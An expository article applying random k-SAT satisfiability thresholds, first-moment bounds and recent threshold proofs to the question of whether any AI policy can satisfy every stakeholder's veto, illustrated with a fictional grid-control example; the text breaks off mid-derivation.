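# Random constraint satisfaction thresholds and the chance that any AI policy satisfies every veto

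## What does it mean for vetoes to leave no acceptable AI policy?

A constraint satisfaction problem asks whether any one option can meet every requirement on a list. This question arises in AI governance when several parties, such as a regulator, an internal safety team and the people a system affects, can each block the system's deployment. If each party has conditions it will not give up, the designers need a system that meets all of them, and such a system may not exist. For several decades mathematicians and physicists have studied a simplified version of the problem, random k-SAT, in which the requirements are chosen at random. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) explains the recent proof that solutions to such problems run out abruptly at a fixed ratio of requirements to choices. This result is about random formulas, and applying it to the stakeholders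 of an AI system is a modelling assumption.

### Policies, hard requirements and the safe set

Here, a policy is a complete specification of how an AI system behaves. A hard requirement is a condition that a policy must meet, and no benefit elsewhere can make up for failing it. Someone who would accept weaker record-keeping in return for a cheaper service has only a preference about record-keeping. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) similarly distinguishes trade-offs among objectives from "vertical vetoes", in which safety or legality overrides helpfulness instead of being weighed against it.

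A veto holder is a stakeholder with one or more hard requirements that every adopted policy must meet. The number of veto holders depends on who counts as a stakeholder. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) use the word for everyone a system affects, including the general public. They do not propose giving each of these people a veto, but doing so would create a very long list of requirements.

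The safe set consists of the policies that meet every hard requirement of every veto holder. If A₁, A₂, …, Aₘ are the sets of policies that pass requirements 1 to m, the safe set is their intersection, A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₘ. Adding another veto requirement intersects this set with Aₘ₊₁, which either shrinks it or leaves it unchanged. The safe set can grow only if somebody relaxes a requirement or adds new policies to the menu.

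Vetoes can rule out every policy even when no stakeholder's demands are extreme. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) gives a case with two options and two stakeholders, where the deployed system may choose between the options at random. One stakeholder wants the first option at least 60% of the time and the other wants the second at least 60% of the time, so no mixture satisfies both. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies which options a society consents to, and also allows the answer to be all of them, some or none.

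An empty safe set still leads to some outcome. Choo and colleagues observe that stakeholders commonly judge a proposal against whatever would otherwise run, such as the system already in production. A deadlock leaves that system in place, whether or not it would survive the vetoes.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the ARIA programme

The problem is particularly sharp in guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) define by three components in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. They write that collective deliberation should ideally settle the risk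 criteria in the specification. In a footnote, they add that it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, to relieve the pressure to keep optimising. But their formal condition requires only that the level of satisfaction have an upper limit, at least in theory, so a specification built from many parties' vetoes can meet it even when no policy satisfies every veto.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, took up this approach in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The aim was to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that monitor other AI systems and keep their behaviour within a specification. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* (2024), AI systems should solve the problems that many stakeholders intend through deliberation, not just those that a single operator intends. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024),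 an October call for proposals, offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. ARIA wanted tools to help representative groups deliberate over safety specifications and acceptable risk thresholds, as well as social choice mechanisms or bargaining solutions that could handle "irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences". It later funded six teams and also supported the work of Choo and colleagues.

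In a bargain, each side gives something up in return for something else, but a veto expresses a hard requirement, which its holder by definition will not trade. Bargaining can select among the policies in a safe set. If the set is empty, bargaining can help only by revealing that a requirement was softer than its holder first said.

The programme's focus has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected and that ARIA had dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. His successor, Nora Ammann, set out the new direction in May 2026. The £18 million earmarked for machine learning now goes to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than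 before. Applications start with cybersecurity, and ARIA has cancelled a planned second round on cyber-physical systems, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. Ammann still lists preference aggregation and bargaining among the open challenges, including cases where information about people's preferences is incomplete. But this stakeholder problem is now less central to the programme, since a formally verified firewall will probably provoke fewer clashes of values than an AI system that runs part of a power grid.

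### Three design choices and five vetoes

A small fictional case shows how a safe set can become empty. An AI system will control switching on a regional electricity grid, and its designers have three yes/no choices left: whether it keeps a permanent log of its actions, whether it waits for human sign-off before each action, and whether it may shut itself down when it detects a fault. Each choice is a Boolean variable, which takes one of two values, and a policy in this model is one setting of all n variables. With n = 3, there are 2³ = 8 policies.

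Five stakeholders hold vetoes. The operators' union rejects any policy that combines logging with sign-off, because the log would become a permanent file on each operator's decisions. The grid company rejects self-shutdown without sign-off, because the system could drop out of service with nobody following what it was doing. The safety regulator rejects any policy with neither sign-off nor self-shutdown, because nothing would stop a fault from spreading. The accident investigator rejects self-shutdown without a log, because nobody could reconstruct what had happened. The insurer rejects any policy with neither a log nor self-shutdown, because it would have to pay for long faults that it could not trace.

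| Log | Sign-off | Self-shutdown | Who strikes it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | union |
| yes | yes | no | union |
| yes | no | yes | grid company |
| yes | no | no | regulator |
| no | yes | yes | investigator |
| no | yes | no | insurer |
| no | no | yes | grid company, investigator |
| no | no | no | regulator, insurer |

If the five speak in the order the text introduces them, the number of surviving policies falls from eight to six, four, two, one and then zero. The insurer seems responsible for the failure only because it speaks last. Removing any one of the five vetoes would leave at least one acceptable policy, so any four of the parties could have agreed. Each veto is also narrow, rejecting just two of the eight policies.

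Each demand here is a clause, which is a requirement that rules out exactly one combination of values for k design choices, with k = 2 here. Logicians usually write a clause as a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold, so the union's clause would be written "no log or no sign-off". The two forms are equivalent because, as Gamarnik notes, only one setting of a clause's k variables violates it. A clause on k choices therefore rejects one policy in every 2ᵏ.

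In the formula, design choices become variables, hard requirements become clauses, and the safe set becomes the set of solutions, meaning the settings that satisfy every clause. A stakeholder with a broader demand needs more than one clause. For example, someone who insists on human sign-off whatever else the system does would need both the grid company's clause and the regulator's, which together rule out every policy without sign-off. Any requirement on a finite list of yes/no choices can be written as clauses, if necessary by excluding each forbidden combination separately, although there may be many combinations to exclude.

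### Passing, existing and finding

Discussions of whether a policy is "possible" tend to run together three questions that have different answers and different remedies.

Testing a policy means checking it against each requirement. For written-out clauses, this takes m short checks. In guaranteed safe AI, the verifier does the checking, which is much harder because the requirements concern effects in the world and the verifier has to assess those effects using the world model.

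Whether any policy passes is a question about the whole safe set. A verifier can reject a thousand candidates without settling it, because the next one might pass. Listing all eight policies in the table above settles it for that example, but 60 yes/no choices give more than a billion billion policies. Hébert-Dufresne, Landry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governance as a complex, networked, democratic, satisfiability problem* that deciding whether a solution exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method answers quickly in every large case.

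A policy that passes every veto may exist without anyone being able to find it, because a proof that solutions exist need not produce one. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) cites a search algorithm by Amin Coja-Oghlan that works on random formulas only up to a constraint density well below the one at which solutions disappear.

If one policy fails, the designers can try another. If a search finds no acceptable policy, a better search may still find one. If somebody has proved that the safe set is empty, more searching won't help, and Choo and colleagues recommend adding mitigations or safer modes of operation to the menu instead.

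### Random requirements as a baseline

The five vetoes on the grid system were chosen to conflict. Picking clauses at random shows how often a conflict would arise by chance. With three variables and k = 2, there are 12 different clauses, four for each pair of variables. Of the 792 ways to pick five different clauses, 108 leave no acceptable policy, or about 14%. The share is 2% with four clauses, 38% with six, 85% with eight, and 100% with ten or more. Three clauses always leave an acceptable policy, because they rule out at most six of the eight policies.

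Random k-SAT is the same exercise on a large scale. The model has n variables and m clauses, and each clause forbids one of the 2ᵏ combinations of values that k of the variables can take. The k variables and the forbidden combination are chosen uniformly at random, independently of the other clauses. The ratio m/n is the clause density, which for the grid system is 5/3. *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* (Achlioptas and Vorobyev, 2026) defines an event as happening "with high probability" if its probability tends to 1 as n grows. For example, n tosses of a fair coin include at least one head with high probability, because the chance of none is 1/2ⁿ. A statement of this kind describes the limit of large n, so by itself it guarantees nothing about a system with three or even thirty design choices.

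The model is appealing because it leaves out politics. Nobody in it is hostile, coordinates with others, or exaggerates a demand to gain leverage. Conflict depends only on the number of choices, the number of requirements, and how many choices each requirement touches. The model can therefore serve as a baseline. If a real group of stakeholders deadlocks much sooner or much later than random clauses would, the structure of its demands must account for the difference.

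The model is plainly false as a description of stakeholders. In the model, a regulator is as likely to forbid keeping a log as to require one, and one safety group's demands are independent of another's. Real demands cluster, and some design choices attract far more attention than others. The density at which random formulas stop having solutions therefore does not predict when a negotiation over an AI system will fail.

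No published work appears to apply random k-SAT to the veto holders of an AI system. The closest model is one of governance by Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, which does not concern AI. Its variables are public decisions and its constraints are logical relations between them. For example, a plot of land can become a reservoir or farmland but not both, and either use needs higher taxes. In one experiment, they gave 500 simulated agents 20 decisions with random constraints and had groups of 20 agents settle them one at a time. Letting two members of each group carry over from earlier groups raised the coherence of the decisions by 57% on average, at one density of constraints, and lowered satisfaction with the outcome by 3%. Coherence is the share of constraints met, so breaking a constraint lowers the score, whereas a veto would reject the whole set of decisions. The constraints also differ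 from vetoes because they come from the logic of the decisions, while the agents' wishes are modeled separately as opinions.

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) models conflict among humans and AI systems by sampling pairs of agents and checking whether their goals clash. Among the five veto holders of the grid system, no pair would clash, because the requirements of any two, or even any four, can be met together. The deadlock appears only when all five requirements apply. Choo and colleagues model vetoes over AI deployment directly, with a safe set that may be empty, but they study how many accept-or-reject questions an algorithm needs in the worst case. Their model can't give the probability that the safe set is empty, because that depends on how the requirements arise, and the model makes no assumption about that.

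## How many independent vetoes can a set of policies survive?

The chance of a deadlock depends on how requirements arise, and the simplest assumption is that every verdict is random and independent of the others. Suppose there are N policies on the menu and m hard requirements, one from each veto holder for now. Each policy passes each requirement with probability p. On average, a requirement with p = 0.5 eliminates half the menu, and one with p = 0.99 eliminates one policy in a hundred. Real stakeholders don't decide at random, but the model has only three parameters and can be solved exactly.

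### One policy against a million

If a policy survives each veto independently with probability p, it survives all m vetoes with probability pᵐ. With p = 0.5, fewer than one policy in a thousand survives ten vetoes.

Language models show a similar decline when they must follow many instructions at once. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models writing tasks with one to twelve checkable constraints, such as a banned letter or a fixed number of paragraphs. With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. Failures on different constraints were nearly independent. Eight independent constraints at 41% each would all be met less than 0.1% of the time, but the 41% is an average over strong and weak models, and the strong ones complete far more than their share of the tasks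 in full. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a 2026 test of five models, almost no essays obeyed every rule when there were 80.

A menu of N policies offers N chances of survival, so the expected number of survivors is N pᵐ. If the policies' fates are also independent of each other, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − pᵐ)ᴺ. This is the chance that the safe set is empty. Twenty yes/no design choices give N = 2²⁰, or about a million policies, and with p = 0.5 the model gives these results:

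| Vetoes | Chance that a given policy survives | Expected survivors | Chance that the safe set is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 | about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 32 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 18 | 1 in 262,144 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 22 | 1 in 4.2 million | 1/4 | 0.78 |
| 25 | 1 in 34 million | 1/32 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1/1,024 | 0.999 |

Each veto halves a single policy's chance of surviving. With a million policies, at least one is still almost certain to survive fifteen vetoes, but the chance that none survives rises from 2% after eighteen vetoes to 78% after 22. Checking only whether an acceptable policy still existed would reveal no problem at fifteen vetoes, although only about 32 of the million policies would remain. Counting the survivors would give much earlier warning.

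The chance that no policy on the menu passes all m requirements, leaving the safe set empty, is within pᵐ of exp(−N pᵐ), where exp(x) means e to the power x. At twenty vetoes the error is less than one in a million. This follows from a result in Cipriani and Feidt (2015), *Rates of convergence for extremes of geometric random variables*, about the largest of many independent counts, where each count is the number of successes before a first failure. Here, a policy's count is the number of requirements it passes before it fails one, so the safe set is empty when the largest count is below m.

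Because this approximation depends only on the product N pᵐ, adding policies shifts the curve to the right without stretching it. The chance of an empty safe set rises from 10% to 90% over about 3.1/ln(1/p) vetoes, which is between four and five at p = 0.5 and about 29 at p = 0.9. This rise is sudden only relative to the number of vetoes before it. With twenty design choices and p = 0.5, the range from 10% to 90% is about a fifth as long as the range from zero to twenty vetoes. With a thousand design choices and the same p, it still spans four to five vetoes, but they come after nearly a thousand others.

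### The break-even point

The expected number of survivors reaches one when N pᵐ = 1. Taking logarithms gives ln N = m ln(1/p), so the break-even number of vetoes is

m∗ = ln N / ln(1/p).

For N = 2²⁰, this is 20 vetoes at p = 0.5, about 132 at p = 0.9 and about 1,379 at p = 0.99. If the policies are independent, the safe set is empty with that many vetoes with probability close to 1/e, or 37%, as in the table.

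A menu of N policies has a budget of ln N, and each requirement uses ln(1/p) of it, where p is the chance that a policy meets the requirement. These amounts add up even when the requirements differ in severity. With twenty yes/no choices, ten vetoes at p = 0.5 use half the budget, and another 66 at p = 0.9 use the rest.

Doubling N adds only ln 2 / ln(1/p) to the break-even number, which is one veto at p = 0.5, between six and seven at p = 0.9 and 69 at p = 0.99. One more yes/no design choice doubles the menu, so it offsets just one more veto that rules out half of all policies. Milder demands help far more. If the stakeholders soften their requirements from p = 0.5 to p = 0.9, the break-even number for a menu of a million policies rises from 20 to 132. Reaching 132 without softening them would take about 2¹³² policies.

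*The Constrainedness of Search* (Gent, MacIntyre and colleagues, 1996) turns the same budget into a general measure for random constraint problems. Its "constrainedness" equals m/m∗ in this model, the fraction of the budget that the requirements have used. The paper conjectures that solutions run out when constrainedness is near 1, and in the problems it compares, they usually ran out between 0.75 and 1. The value was 0.96 for dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, 0.84 for colouring a network with three colours so that no neighbours match, and 0.75 for finding a round trip through a set of cities below a given length. The break-even formula was a little optimistic for all three because it ignores dependence between candidate solutions.

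### The first-moment bound

Real policy options resemble each other. Two versions of a grid controller that differ only in how long they keep their logs will usually please and offend the same people. Treating policies as independent ignores this resemblance. Physicists make a similar simplification in Bernard Derrida's random energy model. As *The Quantum Adiabatic Algorithm applied to random optimization problems* (2012) explains, the model gives every configuration of a system an independent energy and discards the correlations between configurations.

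Even without independence between policies, the expected number of survivors still limits the chance that an acceptable policy exists. Let Z be the number of policies in the safe set. Since Z is a whole number and never negative,

E[Z] = 1·P(Z = 1) + 2·P(Z = 2) + 3·P(Z = 3) + …
≥ P(Z = 1) + P(Z = 2) + P(Z = 3) + …
= P(Z ≥ 1).

The chance that the safe set is non-empty is at most the expected number of policies in it. This is a case of Markov's inequality, called the first-moment bound because the first moment of a random quantity is its expected value.

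Expected values add up even when the quantities involved depend on each other. E[Z] is therefore N times the chance that a single policy survives, however closely the policies are tied together. Independence between requirements matters only for the next step, which writes that chance as pᵐ. Together these give

P(safe set is non-empty) ≤ N pᵐ.

With a million policies and 25 vetoes at p = 0.5, the chance that at least one policy is acceptable is at most 1/32, or about 3%, however similar the policies are to one another.

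Resemblance among policies can greatly lower the chance that any of them survives. If all N policies are copies of one design under different names, they pass or fail together. After 15 vetoes the expected number of survivors is still 32, but the safe set contains all million policies with probability 1 in 32,768 and is otherwise empty. The chance that it is empty is 99.997%, compared with about 10⁻¹⁴ when the policies are independent. The expected number of acceptable policies can therefore be large even when there is almost certainly none.

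Vasileva's experiments show a milder case of the same effect. She gave three models five attempts at each task and counted a success if any attempt met every constraint. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have risen by at most 51 to 54 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest gains she observed were 22 to 24 points. The gains were smaller because the models tended to repeat their failures from one attempt to the next, even though failures on different constraints within a single attempt were nearly independent.

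The figure N pᵐ does not hold when the requirements are dependent. If every veto holder makes the same demand, a policy that satisfies one of them satisfies them all, so its chance of survival is p instead of pᵐ. Correlated approval can therefore keep a safe set nonempty well past the break-even point.

The power-grid example is small enough to compare the bound with the exact probability. Each of its eight policies violates three of the twelve possible clauses. If six different clauses are drawn at random, a given policy survives with probability 1/11. The bound is the expected number of survivors, 8/11 or 0.73, while the actual chance that some policy survives is 62%. With eight clauses, the bound and the actual chance are both 14.5%, because eight different clauses never leave more than one policy.

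### An upper limit for random k-SAT

In random k-SAT, n yes/no variables give N = 2ⁿ policies, and a fixed policy passes a random clause with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The clauses are independent, which is all that the calculation needs. Gamarnik uses the resulting formula to show that the threshold cannot be arbitrarily high:

E[Z] = 2ⁿ(1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᵐ.

The expected number of solutions falls below one when the clause density m/n exceeds ln 2 / ln(1/(1 − 2⁻ᵏ)). For k = 3, this is ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19 clauses per variable. At any fixed density above this value, the expected number shrinks exponentially as n grows, so with high probability a large formula has no solution.

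For larger k, ln(1/(1 − 2⁻ᵏ)) is close to 2⁻ᵏ, so the limit is close to 2ᵏ ln 2. The exact formula gives 10.7 clauses per variable for k = 4, 21.8 for k = 5 and about 709 for k = 10. Adding one design choice to every clause roughly doubles the number of clauses the bound allows, because each clause then rejects half as many policies.

In *The Threshold for Random k-SAT is 2^k log 2*, Achlioptas and Peres credit John Franco and Marvin Paull with the general limit in the early 1980s. According to *A new upper bound for 3-SAT* (2008), many groups had independently found the figure of 5.19 since 1983. Achlioptas and Moore note in *Random k-SAT* that similar upper limits are easy to derive for many other constraint problems that seem to change abruptly from solvable to unsolvable.

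The first-moment bound applies to small systems, not only in the limit as n tends to infinity. With 30 design choices and 180 random clauses on three choices each, the expected number of policies that satisfy every clause is 0.039, so the chance that at least one exists is below 4%.

The figure of 5.19 is only an upper limit, because the policies in random k-SAT are not independent. Achlioptas and Peres calculate that two policies that agree on a share a of the variables both pass a random clause with probability 1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ + 2⁻ᵏaᵏ. For k = 3, this is 0.766 when they agree on half the variables, the same as for independent policies, and 0.841 when they agree on nine-tenths. Similar policies therefore tend to survive together, so a few formulas with enormous numbers of similar solutions can raise the average while most formulas have none. At 4.5 clauses per variable, the expected number of solutions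 still grows by almost 10% with each added variable. Yet large formulas at that density almost surely have no solution, because *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, 2026) proves that this is true at any density above 4.268.

In some random problems, solutions last right up to the break-even point, where the expected number of solutions equals one. In *Exact Phase Transitions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Xu and Li proposed such a problem, Model RB, in which the number of possible values for each variable grows with the number of variables n, as nᵅ for a constant α. Each requirement involves k variables and allows a share p of their combinations. Xu and Li proved that the threshold is exactly at the break-even point if α is greater than 1/k and p is at least 1/k. With so many values available, two policies picked at random agree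 on only a small share of their variables, so whether one meets the requirements is almost independent of whether the other does.

The transition in Model RB is also narrow. Its threshold is at a number of requirements proportional to n ln n. *On the Scaling Window of Model RB* (Zhao, Xu and Zheng, 2008) shows that the number of requirements beyond the threshold needed to push the chance of a solution below any chosen small level does not grow with n. Below the threshold, the transition can span more requirements, but their share of the total still shrinks toward zero as n grows. The simple model with independent policies therefore fits designers who can choose among many settings for each feature better than designers who can only turn each feature on or off.

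### Veto holders with several requirements

So far each veto holder has brought one requirement. If s holders bring r independent requirements each, then m = rs, and the break-even number of holders is

s∗ = ln N / (r ln(1/p)).

If each holder has r requirements, a menu can therefore accommodate only 1/r as many holders. At p = 0.9, a million policies can accommodate about 132 holders with one requirement each, but only 26 with five each and 13 with ten each. A policy has a 35% chance of meeting all ten of a holder's requirements, so ten mild requirements restrict the menu more than one that rules out half the policies. To accommodate 132 holders with ten requirements each, the designers would need about 200 yes/no choices instead of 20.

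Dividing by exactly r assumes that one holder's requirements are independent of each other. In the grid example, the two clauses that make human sign-off compulsory each rule out a different quarter of the policies, so together they rule out half. Two independent requirements that each rule out a quarter would together rule out 7/16 on average. A holder whose requirements largely repeat each other would rule out less than that, so some policy could survive more such holders than the formula predicts.

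## Where does random k-SAT stop having solutions, and how sharply?

When each clause involves three design choices, the first-moment bound rules out solutions in large random formulas above a density of 5.19 clauses per design choice. A calculation from statistical physics puts the true limit at about 4.267. For more than thirty years, nobody could prove that solutions run out at one fixed density, except when each clause involves two choices or very many. In 2026 Gaia Carenini proved it for every number k of choices per clause, and OpenAI published a second proof soon afterwards.

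### The conjecture and the physicists' prediction

Vašek Chvátal and Bruce Reed conjectured in 1992 that each k has a satisfiability threshold. With high probability, a large random formula has a solution below this clause density and none above it. They proved the conjecture for k = 2, where the threshold is exactly one clause per variable. Clauses on two choices are easier to analyse because each is an if-then rule. For example, the union's veto on the grid system means that if the system keeps a log, it does not wait for sign-off. A formula made of these clauses has no solution exactly when, for some variable, chains of such rules lead from one value to the other and back. This description does not extend to clauses on three or more choices.

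Ehud Friedgut proved in 1999 that the transition is sharp for every k. In Vorobyev's concrete version, the densities at which the chance of a solution falls below 90% and below 10% become arbitrarily close as n grows. But Friedgut's theorem does not show that these densities approach a fixed value. It would allow a transition near 4.2 clauses per variable for even n and near 4.3 for odd n, as long as both transitions kept narrowing.

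Physicists had meanwhile predicted the threshold using the cavity method, which treats the surroundings of each variable as a random tree and calculates how likely the clauses there are to force the variable's value. From this it estimates how many separate clusters of solutions exist. The predicted threshold is the density at which this estimate reaches zero. Stephan Mertens, Marc Mézard and Riccardo Zecchina obtained about 4.267 for k = 3. According to Gamarnik, mathematicians have confirmed values from this family of methods in many papers, although the method itself remains a heuristic.

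For random k-SAT, Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun proved that the threshold exists and equals the predicted value for every k above some constant. They did not specify the constant, but Achlioptas and Vorobyev point out that even the upper bound, the easier half of the proof, requires k to be at least 3,269 as written. The proof therefore did not cover clauses on three, four or ten design choices.

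### The proofs of 2026

Carenini's approach used the width of the transition, or scaling window, which is the number of added clauses over which the chance of a solution falls from, say, 90% to 10%. Friedgut's argument, with an appendix by Jean Bourgain, showed that this width is at most of order n/log log n clauses. Emmanuel Abbe and Andrea Montanari later showed that a somewhat narrower window, at most of order n/(log n)¹⁺ᵟ for some δ > 0, would settle the whole conjecture, because the location of the transition would then have to converge.

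*The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT* (Carenini, August 2026) reduced the bound to order n/log n, the first improvement in more than 25 years. With a million variables, log log n is about 2.6 and log n is about 13.8, so the change is substantial. However, the new bound just misses the Abbe–Montanari condition.

The argument also shows why it yields exactly one power of log n. Suppose the window has width n/K. Then, by a theorem of Keevash, Lifshitz, Long and Minzer, there is a set of about K clauses whose addition would raise the chance of an empty safe set by at least e⁻ᶜᴷ, where c is a constant. Carenini proved that a number of random clauses exponential in K can take the place of this set. But adding D random clauses raises the chance by at most about D/√n. Both bounds can hold only if K is at least of order log n, so the window is at most of order n/log n.

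A second report by Carenini replaced the logarithm with a power of n, which made the window far narrower than Abbe and Montanari had required and proved the conjecture for every k ≥ 3. OpenAI's proof, in a preprint dated 25 September 2026, instead limits how much the clause count at which solutions vanish can vary from one formula to another. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists it with OpenAI's results on the variance and computability of these thresholds. Both proofs imply that the transition is sharp without assuming Friedgut's theorem.

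These proofs establish that a threshold exists without giving its value. *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula* (Panchenko, 2026) gives an exact formula for it. Mohsen Bayati, Gamarnik and Prasad Tetali had already proved that the smallest number of clauses any policy violates, divided by n, approaches a limit as n grows. The limit is zero at low densities and positive at high ones, and the threshold is the largest density at which it is zero.

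Panchenko's formula expresses this limit through an infinite family of trials. Each trial specifies how to generate random inputs and gives a lower bound on the number of violations per variable. A single trial with a positive bound proves that a density lies above the threshold, but proving that a density lies below it requires ruling out a positive bound from every trial, which is much harder. This helps explain why the upper bounds for small k are now precise to several decimal places while the lower bounds are not.

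### Values for three to ten choices per clause

For k = 3, upper bounds on the threshold fell from 5.191 to 4.506 and then 4.4898, before Vorobyev lowered the bound to 4.268 in October 2026. In November, Achlioptas and Vorobyev proved that the threshold is at most the cavity prediction for every k ≥ 3, which gives an upper bound of 4.26678 for k = 3, rounded to five decimals.

Both papers use interpolation, which gradually replaces the clauses with random constraints on single variables and bounds how much the smallest possible number of violations changes. Vorobyev, for instance, keeps one variable of a three-variable clause and substitutes coin tosses for the other two. Once only single-variable constraints remain, the minimum number of violations is easy to count because each variable can be considered separately. If a variable has active constraints against both of its values, at least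 one is violated whichever value it takes. If there are enough such variables, the original formula must have violations too.

The table lists the predicted values and the first-moment bounds, all in clauses per variable. Achlioptas and Vorobyev calculated the predicted values to at least two decimals and proved that they are upper bounds.

| k | Predicted threshold | First-moment bound | Difference |
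|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.267 | 5.191 | 0.924 |
| 4 | 9.932 | 10.740 | 0.808 |
| 5 | 21.117 | 21.832 | 0.715 |
| 6 | 43.37 | 44.01 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 87.785 | 88.376 | 0.591 |
| 8 | 176.543 | 177.099 | 0.556 |
| 9 | 354.010 | 354.545 | 0.534 |
| 10 | 708.915 | 709.436 | 0.521 |

If the predicted threshold is right, the first-moment bound is 22% too high for k = 3 but less than 0.1% too high for k = 10. For large k, the predicted threshold is close to 2ᵏ ln 2 − (1 + ln 2)/2 and the first-moment bound is close to 2ᵏ ln 2 − (ln 2)/2, so the difference approaches half a clause per variable.

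Nobody has proved that the threshold equals the predicted value for small k. The prediction corresponds to a restricted class of Panchenko's trials, those with a single step of replica symmetry breaking. A more elaborate trial might give a positive bound at a lower density, which would put the threshold below the prediction. Ding, Sly and Sun's theorem rules this out for sufficiently large k, and Panchenko lists the remaining cases as an open problem.

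The best lower bound that Vorobyev cites for k = 3 is 3.52, which two groups obtained independently by analysing algorithms that search for solutions. Any threshold for k = 3 must therefore lie between 3.52 and 4.26678. The bounds are proportionally much closer for longer clauses. At k = 10, Achlioptas and Peres proved a lower bound of 704.94, within 0.6% of the upper bound.

### Why the average is too optimistic

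For an AI system with 1,000 yes/no design choices and random clauses on three choices each, the expected number of acceptable policies stays above one until there are 5,191 clauses. The predicted threshold is about 4,267 clauses, where the expected number is still about 4 × 10⁵³.

The excess comes from rare formulas with very many similar solutions. With 4,500 clauses, the expected number of solutions is about 10⁴⁰, but it rises to more than 10⁷⁶ if one particular policy is known to satisfy every clause. Most of these solutions match that policy on roughly 78% of the design choices. One formula with 10⁷⁶ solutions in every 10³⁶ draws is enough to produce an average of 10⁴⁰, even if every other draw has no solution.

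Multiplying pass rates to estimate the size of a safe set can therefore be off by 40 orders of magnitude for a typical case.

### Frozen variables

OpenAI's proof, as Gamarnik presents it, concerns the moment when one more clause leaves a formula without solutions. A new clause forbids one combination of values for k variables. If any of those variables takes a different value in some remaining solution, that solution satisfies the clause. The new clause therefore eliminates every remaining solution only if all k variables are frozen at the forbidden values, meaning that they take those values in every remaining solution.

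The grid system is a small example of the rule. After the vetoes of the union, the grid company and the regulator, two policies remain. Both have human sign-off and no log, and they differ only on self-shutdown. Only one of the twelve possible clauses on two choices would now empty the safe set, the clause that forbids sign-off without a log. The investigator's veto then removes one of the two policies, which freezes all three choices. Three of the twelve clauses would now eliminate the last policy, including the insurer's demand.

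If f of the n variables are frozen, each position in a random clause picks a frozen variable with probability f/n, and forbids the value at which it is frozen half the time. The chance that the clause leaves no solution is therefore

(f/2n)ᵏ.

This is exact if a clause may pick the same variable more than once, and allowing that does not move the threshold. With k = 3, the chance is 0.15³, or about 0.003, when 30% of the variables are frozen, and 0.45³, or about 0.09, when 90% are. Tripling the frozen share thus makes the next clause 27 times as likely to eliminate every remaining solution. If every variable is frozen, only one solution remains, and a random clause eliminates it with probability 1/8.

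Adding clauses can only remove solutions, so a frozen variable stays frozen as long as any solution remains. Once 30% of the variables are frozen, each further clause has at least a 1 in 296 chance of emptying the safe set. Solutions therefore last for at most 296 further clauses on average, regardless of the number of variables. At that point 70% of the design choices may still be open, and only a veto that touches none of them can empty the safe set.

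### From frozen variables to a fixed threshold

To turn this rule into a theorem, OpenAI first proved that frozen variables are rare for most of the process. Averaged over all clause counts from zero to 2ᵏ⁺¹n, the expected number of frozen variables is at most a constant times n¹ᐟᵏ. For k = 3 and a million variables, n¹ᐟᵏ is 100. The range extends well past the point where solutions disappear, and a formula with no solutions counts as having no frozen variables.

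The proof removes one variable, x, from every clause that contains it, leaving those clauses with k − 1 variables. If x was frozen, the shortened clauses must contradict the rest of the formula. Otherwise some assignment to the other variables would satisfy every clause, and x could take either value. Whether x is frozen therefore depends on how easily a few shortened clauses can make the rest of the formula unsatisfiable.

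A clause on k − 1 variables is more likely than one on k to leave no solution, because fewer variables have to be frozen for it to do so. But about 2n¹ᐟᵏ clauses on k variables are together at least as likely to leave no solution, apart from a small error. For n = 1,000 and k = 3, twenty clauses on three variables can replace one clause on two. The chance that x is frozen after m clauses is therefore at most the fall in the chance of a solution when a few multiples of n¹ᐟᵏ further clauses are added, plus the error. Since the chance of a solution never rises as clauses are added and can fall by at most one overall, adding up these falls over all values of m gives a total of order n¹ᐟᵏ, which is the bound on frozen variables.

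Suppose random clauses arrive one at a time, and let H be the largest number of clauses for which a solution still exists. H, which probabilists call a hitting time, varies from one sequence of clauses to another. Removing a clause may delay the point at which solutions vanish. By the Efron–Stein inequality, the variance of H is at most the sum, over all clauses, of the expected square of this delay.

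A missing clause delays the end only if the formula without it still has solutions while the formula with it has none. The frozen-variable rule gives the chance of this, and the bound on frozen variables keeps the expected squared delay to the order of n²ᐟᵏ. Summing over a number of clauses proportional to n gives

Var(H) ≤ C n¹⁺²ᐟᵏ

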